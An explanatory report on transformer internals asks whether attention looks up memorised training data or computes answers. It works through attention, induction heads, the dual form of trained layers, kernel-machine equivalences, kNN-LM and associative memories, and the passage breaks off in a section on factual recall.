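# Does transformer attention look up memorised training data, or does the model compute its answers?

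## What attention reads, and three meanings of "lookup"

A large language model is a neural network that estimates which word or word fragment comes next in a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design from 2017. Their best-known component is attention, which lets the network use earlier parts of a text when it predicts the next part. Attention works by matching. A common sceptical account treats this as retrieval, in which the model matches the prompt against text that it stored in training, returns whatever followed there, and so derives nothing for itself. But the fact that attention works by matching doesn't settle what it matches against, or whether the model can also work things out.

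### From prompt to next token

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers), so each position in the text has its own vector, which the layers then update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this updated vector the residual stream. The layers come in pairs, and each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. In each pair, a set of attention heads moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a feed-forward layer (often called the MLP) transforms each position separately. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 of these pairs. At the end, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model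 again.

The weights are the numbers that define all these steps. Training adjusts them on an enormous body of text to make the actual next token more probable. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a prompt changes only the vectors that pass through the model. The weights are all the model keeps from its training data, so a training document can influence an answer only through them.

### One attention head, worked by hand

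At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices, which gives three shorter vectors. The query stands for what the position seeks, the key for what it offers for matching, and the value for what it passes on when matched. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, combined them like this:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

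Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. QK^T contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A high dot product means a good match. Dividing by the square root of d_k keeps queries and keys with many entries from producing scores so large that training stalls. Softmax then raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the average of the values in those proportions. The literature calls the proportions "attention weights", but they change with every prompt, so this report calls them "shares" to avoid confusion with the model's trained weights. In a language model, a mask also excludes all later positions, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

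The three-token prompt "Aunt Sally Aunt" stands in for a story in which Aunt Sally has appeared once and the word "Aunt" has just come up again. A real residual stream has hundreds or thousands of entries per position, but here it has three, which record whether the token is "Aunt", whether it is "Sally", and whether the previous token was "Aunt". The invented head's query is two numbers, three times the first entry and the first entry itself. Its key is the third and second entries, in that order, and its value is the first and second.

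| Position | Token | Residual stream | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aunt | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | Sally | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | Aunt | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

To predict the fourth token, the model uses the query at position 3. Its dot products with the three keys are 0, 4 and 0. Dividing by the square root of 2 gives 0, 2.83 and 0. Raising *e* to these gives 1, 16.9 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 18.9, gives shares of 0.053, 0.894 and 0.053. The output is 0.053 × (1, 0) + 0.894 × (0, 1) + 0.053 × (1, 0) = (0.106, 0.894). The head multiplies this output by another set of fixed weights and adds the result to the residual stream at position 3. The output's large second number makes "Sally" a more probable next token.

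The words "query" and "key" come from databases, which probably explains some of the appeal of the retrieval account. But the head returns a blend, here mostly "Sally" with a little "Aunt", whereas a database returns a record or nothing. Every number in the table is computed from the prompt's three tokens using the weights, and the formula has no place for a training document. Learned knowledge can still enter through the weights. By the middle layers of a real model, the stream at "Sally" may well encode that Sally is usually a woman's name, which isn't in the prompt, and later heads can pass that along like anything else in the stream.

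A model would need an extra part to search stored text as it runs. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, kNN-LM, which keeps additional knowledge in a separate, stable store and consults it by nearest-neighbour search. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the lack of such a part as a defect. It argues that standard transformers have to imitate retrieval by computing, and use several early layers to piece together a familiar multi-word name. Its remedy, Engram, is a real table in which the last few tokens determine an address and the model fetches the vector stored there. The table contains learned vectors and no passages of text. A chatbot with a search tool does fetch documents, but it places them in the prompt, where attention reads them like any other prompt text.

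### Induction heads: lookup in the prompt

In the worked example, the stream at "Sally" already recorded that "Aunt" came before it. An earlier head had written that information there, and the two heads together are the clearest known case of lookup in a transformer. Elhage and colleagues, who described this arrangement in small models without feed-forward layers, named the second head an induction head. On a sequence A B … A, it works as follows.

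1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token" head attends from each position to the one before and copies that token's identity forward. The stream at B now records "comes after A".
2. When A turns up again, the induction head computes a query from it.
3. The query matches the key at B, because the head computes that key from the "comes after A" record. The match therefore lands one step past the earlier A.
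4. The value at B carries B's identity to the current position, and B becomes more probable as the next token.

The mechanism needs two attention layers, and Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer models but never in one-layer ones. To check that it did not depend on memorised word pairs, they fed a model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. The heads still found the right place and copied the right token. Likewise, if a nonsense string replaced Sally in the toy example and had its own entry in the stream, it would have the key (1, 0) and still receive a share of 0.81, though no training text ever put it after "Aunt". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the heads perform induction "over the context, rather than over the training data". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives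 an everyday example. After "Michael", a model could plausibly continue with Jordan, Jackson or Faraday, and an induction head selects the one that followed "Michael" earlier in the same text.

Learning this helps a model predict ordinary text, which often repeats itself. Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, have already occurred within the preceding 4,000 or so tokens. That figure overstates the amount of copying, since common words like "the" recur anyway. But when they added a dedicated copying component to their models, the models relied on fewer induction heads, as one would expect if such heads normally do the copying.

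Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. They found causal evidence that induction heads account for much of the benefit small models draw from their context, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later removed a small share of these heads from two bigger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to random guessing. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer whose attention shares were random and did not depend on the tokens. When it had to find the partner of a given item among up to 30 random pairs in the prompt, it scored 11%, compared with 100% for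 a standard transformer.

In production models the matching is looser than A B … A suggests. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that match across languages, between opposites, or between kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". In verse, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because both lines end in an "ee" sound, and then copies that line break. Other heads copy whole words or meanings instead of single tokens. When Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, disabled the heads that copy token by token, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. So a paraphrase can also come from lookup in the prompt.

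Induction heads copy material from the prompt, but training data explain why the heads exist. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained small models without the samples that seemed to contribute most to these heads. The removed samples were at most a tenth of the total, and many were repetitive LaTeX or XML code. The heads then formed late or weakly, while removing random samples had no such effect. Yet the models ended up with comparable heads either way, which suggests that the ability comes from the corpus as a whole.

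### Three readings of the claim

"Attention looks up memorised training data" runs together at least three different ideas:

- **Prompt lookup:** attention finds and copies things in the text in front of the model.
- **Learned association:** the weights hold associations from training, and a familiar context calls them up.
- **Attention over the training set:** the model behaves, mathematically, as if it attended to every training example.

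Prompt lookup is well established, but it provides very little support for the sceptic's claim that attention looks up memorised training data. If a user pastes in a contract and the model quotes a clause from it, attention copied that clause from the prompt, and the clause may never have been in the training data.

Models also learn associations, which is probably what most people mean by "lookup". In the simplest example from Elhage and colleagues, "Barack" makes "Obama" more probable, which requires no attention. They could read the attention heads in one-layer models as huge tables of triples, for example "keep … in" followed by "mind", or "keep … at" followed by "bay". A head that makes both phrases more probable must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more probable, because it stores each triple in two separable pieces. A store of actual sentences would not produce this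 error. This does not prove that stored associations are always fragments, since larger models can reproduce long passages word for word. How much of a given text the weights retain has to be tested empirically.

An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that both prompt lookup and learned association can supply the name after "Aunt". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave the model a text about visiting Aunt Sally that broke off after a second "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". They then removed the information that Sally was the name of an aunt or uncle from the keys of the attention heads responsible. The model stopped copying "Sally" and instead offered generic aunt names, based on associations it had learned in training.

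When a model runs, it has only its weights and the prompt, not its training inputs. The idea that it attends over its training set comes from the fact that, for some layers and training methods, one can rewrite the trained layer algebraically as a weighted sum over all its training inputs, and this sum looks much like attention. The formula describes how the weights got their values.

None of the three meanings of "lookup" implies that the model "derives nothing". To establish that, one would have to show that recall alone accounts for the output in question.

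### What counts as computing

Here, "computation" means that the weights contain a procedure that gives right answers for inputs absent from training. This is a more usable standard than reasoning "from first principles", which sceptics often say models do not do. Taken literally, few people meet that standard either, because someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper relies on one-digit sums learned by heart.

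Dong and colleagues trained a small transformer to add ten-digit numbers using 50,000 random pairs, and it scored 98.6% on 4,000 problems that were not in the training set. There are roughly 10^20 such pairs, so the training set covered fewer than one in a quadrillion, and a sum copied from the most similar stored problem would almost always have a wrong digit. The variant with random attention shares, which did very poorly at finding things in the prompt, reached 100% on addition. Looking things up by content and adding numbers evidently require different things of the network.

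An induction head computes by this standard, since it correctly continues random sequences that no corpus contains. It also looks things up, as many procedures do at some step. The standard allows this, since what it rules out is an answer that exists only as a stored reply to a stored question.

The best-documented mixture of this kind is again an addition, 36 + 59. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works it out. One path through the model estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses what amounts to an entry in a memorised table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. The model also used this entry in text that looks nothing like an arithmetic exercise. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the entry helped to predict the year of publication, 1995, and when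 the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model was using a memorised fact as part of a procedure that, as a whole, could not plausibly be called memorised.

A model can also use recall and computation in parallel to produce the same word. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the internal representation of Texas with that of California changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the intermediate step did affect the answer. Such examples are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it works through an approximate copy of the model. The examples show that models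 can mix recall and computation, but not how often they do.

Engineering results support the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues varied the split of a model's spare parameters between extra feed-forward capacity and Engram's lookup table. The model predicted best with about a fifth to a quarter of them in the table, and worse when the share moved too far in either direction. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the table added 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, and, more surprisingly, 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Cheng and colleagues think that looking up stock phrases, which takes little compute, freed the early layers for harder work.

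### The order of the tests

Judging the claim for a particular output therefore means settling several questions, and taking them in this order saves effort.

1. *Was the output memorised?* Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, use the standard criterion. A training passage is extractable if the model, given its opening and always choosing the most probable next token, reproduces the continuation exactly. A match with text in the prompt needs ruling out first, since an induction head can produce that without any help from training data.
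2. *If it was, did attention do the recalling?* Looking at where the heads attend cannot settle this. One has to intervene, for instance as Menta and colleagues do: they make every position in a chosen layer attend only to itself, and check whether the recitation stops.
3. *If it was not, or only in part, did the model compute the rest?* The evidence here comes from variants of the problem that are absent from training, and from changing an intermediate step inside the model, as with Texas and California. A single right answer to a new question is weak evidence, because a guess or a loose association can produce one.
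4. *Which training examples were responsible?* An influence function estimates how the output would change if one example had counted for less. Retraining without the example gives a more direct answer at far greater cost, and Chen and colleagues could afford it only for models of up to 160 million parameters. This question comes last because it arises whatever the earlier answers were: a computed answer has origins in the training data too, though they may lie in thousands of documents, none of which contains it.

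## When a trained layer can be rewritten as attention over its training data

A trained linear layer, which multiplies an input vector by a matrix of weights, can be rewritten in a few lines of algebra as attention over its whole training set. Linear layers perform much of a transformer's computation. They produce the queries, keys and values in every attention head, and a feed-forward layer is typically two linear layers with a simple nonlinear function in between.

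Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer pointed out this result in 1964 for the perceptron, an early neural network. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber applied it to the weight matrices inside deep networks and expressed it in terms of queries, keys and values.

### Deriving the dual form

Suppose a layer with weight matrix W turns an input x into an output y = Wx. During training, the software measures how wrong the model's prediction was (the loss) and works backwards to find how a small change in each entry of y would have changed the loss. Multiplying these numbers by minus the learning rate, a small constant, gives the error signal e, which points in the direction y should have moved to reduce the loss.

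The weight in row i and column j affects the i-th output in proportion to the j-th input. Gradient descent, the standard training method in its plainest form, therefore adds e_i x_j to that weight. For the whole matrix, it adds the product of e, written as a column, and x, written as a row. If the layer starts from W₀ and sees T inputs during training, the updates accumulate:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t x_t^{\top}$$

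When a new input x arrives, each row x_t meets the column x and gives a single number, their dot product:

$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t$$

The sum on the right is structured like attention, with the new input as the query, the training inputs as the keys, and the error signals as the values. This is the dual form. It has no softmax, so the dot products, called scores here, can have any size or sign and need not sum to one.

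For example, both routes give the same answer for a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where W₀ is zero and training consists of three steps.

| Step | Input (key) | Error signal (value) | Score for the query (1, 0) | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) |

The last column adds up to (1.5, −0.5). The ordinary route is to add up the three updates first, which gives

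$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and then to multiply this matrix by (1, 0). That picks out its first column, again (1.5, −0.5).

The two calculations give exactly the same result, but the trained layer performs only the second. It stores only the four numbers in the matrix. The twelve numbers in the key and value columns can't be worked out from those four, so they are lost unless someone recorded them.

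Irie and colleagues estimate that recording the inputs to one self-attention layer of GPT-3 over its 300 billion training tokens would take 14 petabytes. The model's vectors have about 12,000 entries, and a 12,000-by-12,000 weight matrix at the same precision takes about 0.6 gigabytes. The recorded inputs would therefore take about 25 million times as much storage as the matrix.

### Self-attention as retrieval on two levels

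Irie and colleagues conclude that self-attention can be described as two retrievals in a row, which comes close to the sceptic's claim. Linear layers produce a head's queries, keys and values, and each of these layers has a dual form that retrieves from the training data. The softmax then retrieves from what the layers return.

In the prompt "Aunt Sally Aunt", for example, the query at the second "Aunt" would be a blend of error signals from all of training, plus whatever the initial weights contribute. Each error signal would count according to how well the residual stream at its training position matched the stream at the second "Aunt". The head would then compare this query with the keys of the prompt's three tokens, as in the earlier worked example.

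The algebra is correct for a model trained by plain gradient descent. However, "retrieval" overstates what the first level does, because it doesn't select among the training inputs. It combines every training input with a non-zero score into one vector of the usual length, so the softmax still selects only among positions in the prompt.

Except in a network's first layer, the keys at the first level are internal vectors, not text. The model computed them with the weights it had at that point in training, so a sentence that appears early in training and again near the end leaves two different sets of keys.

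### What the experiments looked at

Irie and colleagues trained small networks, recorded the inputs to their linear layers, and checked which training inputs scored highest for a given test input. None of the networks was a transformer. The researchers write that they lacked the resources for the ideal experiment, which would use a large transformer language model.

Their image classifier had two hidden layers and learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Training took 3,000 steps of 128 images each, which gave each layer 384,000 keys. The model reached 97% accuracy. When it correctly classified one test image of a 6, some training images of zeros scored at least as high as the sixes. The sixes scored highest only when the researchers added up the scores for each digit.

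The digit with the highest total in the last layer matched the model's answer 85% of the time when the model was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong. An exact identity should match more often, but these totals leave out the error signals, which are half of the formula. Multiplying each score by the size of its error signal revealed no consistent pattern either, presumably because the size doesn't include the sign.

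In another test, the network learned MNIST first and then Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. It misclassified one clear image of a 1 as a 3, apparently because of interference from pictures of dresses, which are labelled 3 in Fashion-MNIST. Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is "forgotten" in the dual form, since every digit is still in the sum. The network would regain its old accuracy if it could restrict the sum to the digits, but it can't, because its weights contain only the total. A system that stored the individual training examples could do so.

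The language experiments used LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. One model was trained on *Aesop's Fables*, character by character, and another on WikiText-2, about two million words of Wikipedia. For a test sentence that began "Her principal" and described a warship, the best matches in the training data were "Her main", "Her secondary" and "Her primary", all from articles about other warships. The best matches did not include a similarly built sentence about the singer Nina Simone.

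In the Aesop model, the "d" of "a little distance" matched "a single day", "a single dog" and "a single drop". The examples suggest that such a model treats text as similar because of topic and grammar in one case, and little more than spelling in the other. But there are only a handful of them, and they show which training positions scored highly, not how the corrections attached to those positions produce the next word.

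### Why the identity cannot settle the question

The values in the dual form are corrections. They come closest to text in the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. In earlier layers they don't correspond to tokens at all. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation is Meta-Optimizer on Output Projection Layer* that each training example's correction in the output layer is a vector with a 1 for the actual next token and 0 elsewhere, minus the model's predicted probabilities. If the model already gave "mind" a probability of 0.99 after "keep that in", the correction for "mind" is 0.01 before scaling by the learning rate. So once the model has learned a passage well, further repetitions add almost nothing to the sum, however many there are.

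Scores can also be negative. For the query (1, −1), the layer in the example scores its three training inputs 1, −1 and 0, and returns (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). The negative score makes the layer subtract what it learned in step 2, whereas a search engine can only return a document or leave it out.

The rewriting is also not unique, as Irie and colleagues acknowledge. The same matrix is equivalent to a memory with two entries, one pairing the key (1, 0) with the value (1.5, −0.5) and the other pairing the key (0, 1) with the value (0.5, 0.5). Neither value was an error signal during training. Any matrix can be written in a form like this, including one typed in by hand. Irie and colleagues prefer their version because it connects the output to actual training examples. That is a good reason to use it for studying a model's history, but it is not evidence that the layer consults those examples.

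The identity also holds for a layer that has learned a rule, which is the most serious problem for the sceptic. For example, a layer with two inputs, one output and all weights at zero can learn addition from two examples, 1 + 0 = 1 and 0 + 1 = 1. With a squared-error loss and a suitable learning rate, each example produces an error signal of 1, and the weights end up as (1, 1). The layer now adds any two numbers. For the inputs 3 and 5, the dual form gives the two training examples scores of 3 and 5 and values of 1 and 1, so the output is 3 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 8.

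This layer attends over its training data, but it also computes by the standard set out earlier, since 3 + 5 was not in its training. Induction heads also do both, because their queries and keys come from trained matrices even when they continue a string of random tokens. The dual form exists whether a model looks up its answers or computes them, so it can't be evidence for either.

Attention can also be rewritten as training. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (Ren and Liu, 2023) proves that the output of ordinary softmax attention over a prompt equals the prediction of an imaginary second model after one step of gradient descent on the prompt's tokens. This doesn't show that a head actually trains a second model when it reads "Aunt Sally", and the same caution applies to concluding that a trained layer looks up its training data.

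### What survives weight decay and Adam

The derivation assumed plain gradient descent, which Irie and colleagues used for their image classifiers. Developers usually train large language models with an optimiser called Adam, or a related one, and weight decay.

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The update that Gao and colleagues write out for the output layer includes such a term. If each step multiplies the old weights by a factor c just below 1 before adding the new correction, the sum becomes

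$$W = c^{T}W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} c^{\,T-t}\, e_t x_t^{\top}$$

The dual form still holds, but older examples now count for less, so it is no longer quite true that nothing is forgotten. With c at 0.9 and the same three error signals as before, the query (1, 0) gives (1.31, −0.5), because step 1's contribution has shrunk to 0.81 of its original size.

Adam does more damage. It divides each weight's update by a number that reflects how large the gradients for that particular weight have recently been. Call this number s, with one value for each weight at each step. Leaving aside Adam's averaging of successive gradients, the training examples' contribution to the i-th output is

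$$\sum_{t} e_{t,i}\sum_j \frac{x_{t,j}\,x_j}{s_{t,ij}}$$

The inner sum is a dot product in which every entry has its own divisor, and the divisors differ from one output to the next. A training input therefore has a separate score for each output, or a thousand scores in a layer with a thousand outputs. Each score also depends on other training examples, since their gradients helped to set s. One can still write the layer as a sum over its training history, but a query no longer gives each key a single score.

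### Whole networks as kernel machines

The dual form covers one layer at a time. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made a similar claim about entire networks. A kernel machine keeps its training examples and compares each new input with all of them:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{n} a_n K(x, x_n)$$

The kernel K measures similarity, and the coefficients a_n set how much each training example counts. Domingos describes a kernel machine as a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction", and argues that deep networks are approximately equivalent to one. If so, a theorem would seem to support the sceptic's view that the model looks up memorised training data.

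The proof follows the model's output on a new input x as training changes the weights. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction, and what this does to the output at x depends on whether x responds to the same weights. So Domingos measures similarity by gradients. For each input, one lists how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly, and the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their lists. Adding up all the pushes over the course of training gives

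$$f(x) = f_0(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^{T} \ell'_n(t)\, K_t(x,x_n)\, dt$$

Here f₀ is the untrained network, N is the number of training examples, ℓ′ₙ(t) is the slope of the loss on example n at time t, and K_t is the similarity at that time. For a linear model, the list of gradients is the input itself. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) show in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that the kernel K_t is then the ordinary dot product, and that the formula, which is now the dual form again, is exact even for steps of normal size.

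Anything deeper resembles a kernel machine less closely than the title of Domingos's paper suggests. Getting a single coefficient for each training example requires averaging its loss slopes over training, with weights that depend on the query x. In a real kernel machine, the coefficients are the same for every query. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) makes this objection and adds that the bias b also varies with the input, so the result can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine. Courtois and colleagues also find the dependence on x hard to interpret, and prefer to leave the expression as an integral over training.

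Domingos also assumed infinitely small training steps. With finite steps, Courtois and colleagues get an error term that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) removed this error for classifiers by following the test input's gradients continuously along each step. They also made the coefficients fixed by treating the conversion to log-probabilities as part of the network, and made the bias constant by starting the last layer at zero. On a toy problem with three classes, their kernel reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. On MNIST, it needed 200 intermediate points per training step to match well, while the earlier one-point approximation was visibly off.

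An exact version exists, at least for small classifiers with every training step saved. But it doesn't much resemble looking up the nearest example. In the toy problem, Bell and colleagues found that a training point's kernel value was not proportional to its closeness to the query. The network also stayed confident far from all the training data. They concluded that most of the contributions measure an overall change in the network's internal representation, built up from a wide range of data. As with the dual form, the kernel is not guaranteed to be unique, since different paths through the space of weights can give the same outputs.

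Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the theorem to training on random batches and to several optimisers, including Adam. Their formulas describe the average output over many possible training runs, not the output of a particular trained model. For Adam, the remaining error shrinks only with the square root of the learning rate, and the proof lets Adam's averaging settings vary with the learning rate, although they are usually fixed. Guo and colleagues still describe prediction as retrieving and combining stored features of the training data.

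An experiment by Courtois and colleagues bears on whether that language counts against computation. They gave a small network strings of 64 digits, all zeros except for two ones, and trained it to decide whether the middle position lay between the ones. Finding the most similar training string does not solve this task, because two strings can be equally close to a third and have different answers. They trained the network on 1,024 examples with plain gradient descent, the method in Domingos's theorem, except that the theorem assumes infinitely small steps. The network answered correctly on all 2,016 possible strings, and Courtois and colleagues concluded that it had found an optimal algorithm.

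They nevertheless lean towards Domingos's view, mainly because of results on harder tasks. A larger network learned to fill in the outlines of shapes almost perfectly, but failed on a shape much more intricate than any in its training data, although a simple rule solves every case. This is good evidence that the network had not learned the rule, but weaker evidence that the theorem explains why, because the network used a more elaborate optimiser that the theorem did not cover. And when plain gradient descent failed on strings with more than two ones, switching to Adam solved the problem. The kernel formulas apply, more or less, both to networks that learned the rule and to networks that did not, so one has to test the particular network to tell which kind it is.

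### kNN-LM, which does search its training text

Unlike the kernel formulas, kNN-LM consults a separate store. Khandelwal and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and a version for translation, kNN-MT, in 2021. Gao and colleagues describe how kNN-MT builds and uses its store, called a datastore.

1. After training, the model reads through a body of text once more. At every position, the software saves the model's internal vector for the context as a key and the token that actually came next as the value.
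2. When the model is generating text, it computes the same kind of vector for the current context, and the software finds the k nearest keys in the datastore.
3. Each of these neighbours votes for its own next token, and closer neighbours count for more. The votes, scaled to sum to one, form the distribution p_kNN.
4. The system mixes this distribution with the model's own prediction, p_LM:

$$p(y\mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

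Here x is the context, y is a possible next token, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers tune. For example, if λ is 0.25 and the probability of "Sally" is 0.8 based on the neighbours and 0.4 based on the model alone, its probability in the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5.

This system works the way the sceptic describes. Its values are tokens from real text, no vote is negative, and only k entries contribute to each prediction. If each entry also records its source, one can print the passages behind a prediction. An ordinary transformer has only the p_LM part of the formula.

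Nearest-neighbour search can also be rewritten as training. Gao and colleagues show that, if one drops the softmax, adding the neighbours' votes amounts to a gradient-descent update of the output layer. On five German–English datasets, kNN-MT's predictions were closer to those of a model whose output layer they had retrained on the same neighbours than to those of the original model. kNN-LM still counts as a search system because a program reads a datastore on disk.

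The difference matters in practice when somebody wants a document removed. Deleting its entries from the datastore immediately stops them from contributing to predictions, though p_LM still reflects the document if it was also in the model's training data. Subtracting the document's terms from a layer's dual form is possible if someone kept the records, but the result isn't the layer that training without the document would have produced. Without the document, the weights would have been different from the point where training first used it, and so would every later error signal. Influence functions try to estimate that difference.

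## Where learned associations are stored

A standard transformer has no datastore, so if it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", its weights must store the link between the two names. The dual form describes a weight matrix as a sum over training steps. A much shorter sum, with one term per association, better shows what such a matrix can hold.

### Two facts in one matrix

An associative memory is a matrix that stores pairs of input and output vectors. Multiplying the matrix by an input vector returns the matching output vector. The matrix stores each pair as an outer product, which is the output written as a column multiplied by the input written as a row. The updates in the dual form were also outer products. To store several pairs, one adds their outer products.

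Suppose a model represents France as (1, 0) and Japan as (0.28, 0.96), and the answers Paris and Tokyo as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix that stores both capitals is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.28&0.96\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.28&0.96\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying W by France gives (1, 0.28), which is Paris plus 0.28 times Tokyo. Multiplying W by Japan gives (0.28, 1), which is Tokyo plus 0.28 times Paris. The 0.28 is interference, and it equals the dot product of the two input vectors. Orthogonal inputs would cause no interference, because their dot product is zero. The memory still returns the right capital for both countries, because that capital has the highest score.

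*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) applies this idea to image generators. It describes an older refinement by Teuvo Kohonen, which is to choose W to minimise the total recall error instead of adding up outer products. In the example, a matrix with the rows (1, −0.29) and (0, 1.04) recalls both capitals without interference.

In two dimensions, at most two vectors can be orthogonal to each other, but in high dimensions even random vectors are nearly orthogonal. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes et al., 2023) gives the typical dot product of two random vectors of length 1 as about 1/√d, where d is the number of entries. For GPT-3's vectors of about 12,000 entries, that is roughly 0.009.

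If the output vectors are random as well, a matrix can hold far more than d pairs. Each unrelated pair changes a wrong answer's score by the product of two small dot products, or about 1/d. These changes have random signs and partly cancel, so N pairs add up to noise of about √N/d. With d = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the noise is about 0.1. The highest of the 10,000 wrong scores is then usually around 0.4, while the right answer scores about 1. The noise becomes as large as the right answer's score only as N gets close to d², the number of weights in the matrix.

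Training can produce such a matrix. Bietti and colleagues prove that if the input and output vectors stay fixed, gradient descent on next-token prediction yields a sum of outer products with one coefficient for each pair of tokens. The matrix has one number for "France" followed by "Paris", however many training documents contain that pair, and the number doesn't identify those documents.

### What attention heads can store

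In an attention head, the query and key matrices affect the scores only through their product, and the value and output matrices likewise act as a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues therefore treated each head as two matrices, one for each product. The query-key matrix determines which tokens match, and the value-output matrix determines which next tokens become more probable when the head attends to a given token.

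The "keep … in bay" error arises because the query-key matrix links "keep" to the prepositions, while the value-output matrix separately links "keep" to the nouns.

Both matrices can be associative memories, but they don't have to store facts. Bietti and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of characters that mostly followed the statistics of Shakespeare's text. In each sequence, a few "trigger" characters were each always followed by a particular character, chosen anew for that sequence, so a model could predict it only from the prompt. Two-layer models learned to do this with an induction head. They were right over 99% of the time when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% of the time when the triggers changed between sequences. A one-layer model was right about 55% of the time.

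In a simplified version of the model, three sums of outer products are enough to build the induction head:

- The first head's query-key matrix links each position to the one before it.
- The second head's query-key matrix links each token to the "comes after this token" record that the first head left.
- The second head's output matrix links each token it attends to with the same token as an output.

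None of these sums contains a pair like "A is followed by B", which the head has to find in the prompt. The feed-forward layer stores the general statistics, as the log-probability of each character given the one before it. Bietti and colleagues found that this design described the trained matrices surprisingly well, though the output matrix and the feed-forward layer deviated from it late in training.

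The training data also determined how general the mechanism was. When the triggers were fixed, the second head responded only to those few characters, as if it had memorised a list, but when the triggers varied, it responded to any repeated character.

A linear memory is seriously limited because its response to a sum of inputs is the sum of its responses to each one. If the input is "France" plus "capital", the output is what "France" retrieves plus what "capital" retrieves, so the matrix can't store a separate answer for the combination.

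### How many facts fit

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) found two ways around this limitation and calculated how many facts each can store. In their task, a prompt contains one subject (such as France) and one relation (such as capital) among irrelevant tokens, and the model must give the answer (Paris). With S subjects and R relations, there are SR facts. Each relation has at most D possible answers, and no two relations share an answer.

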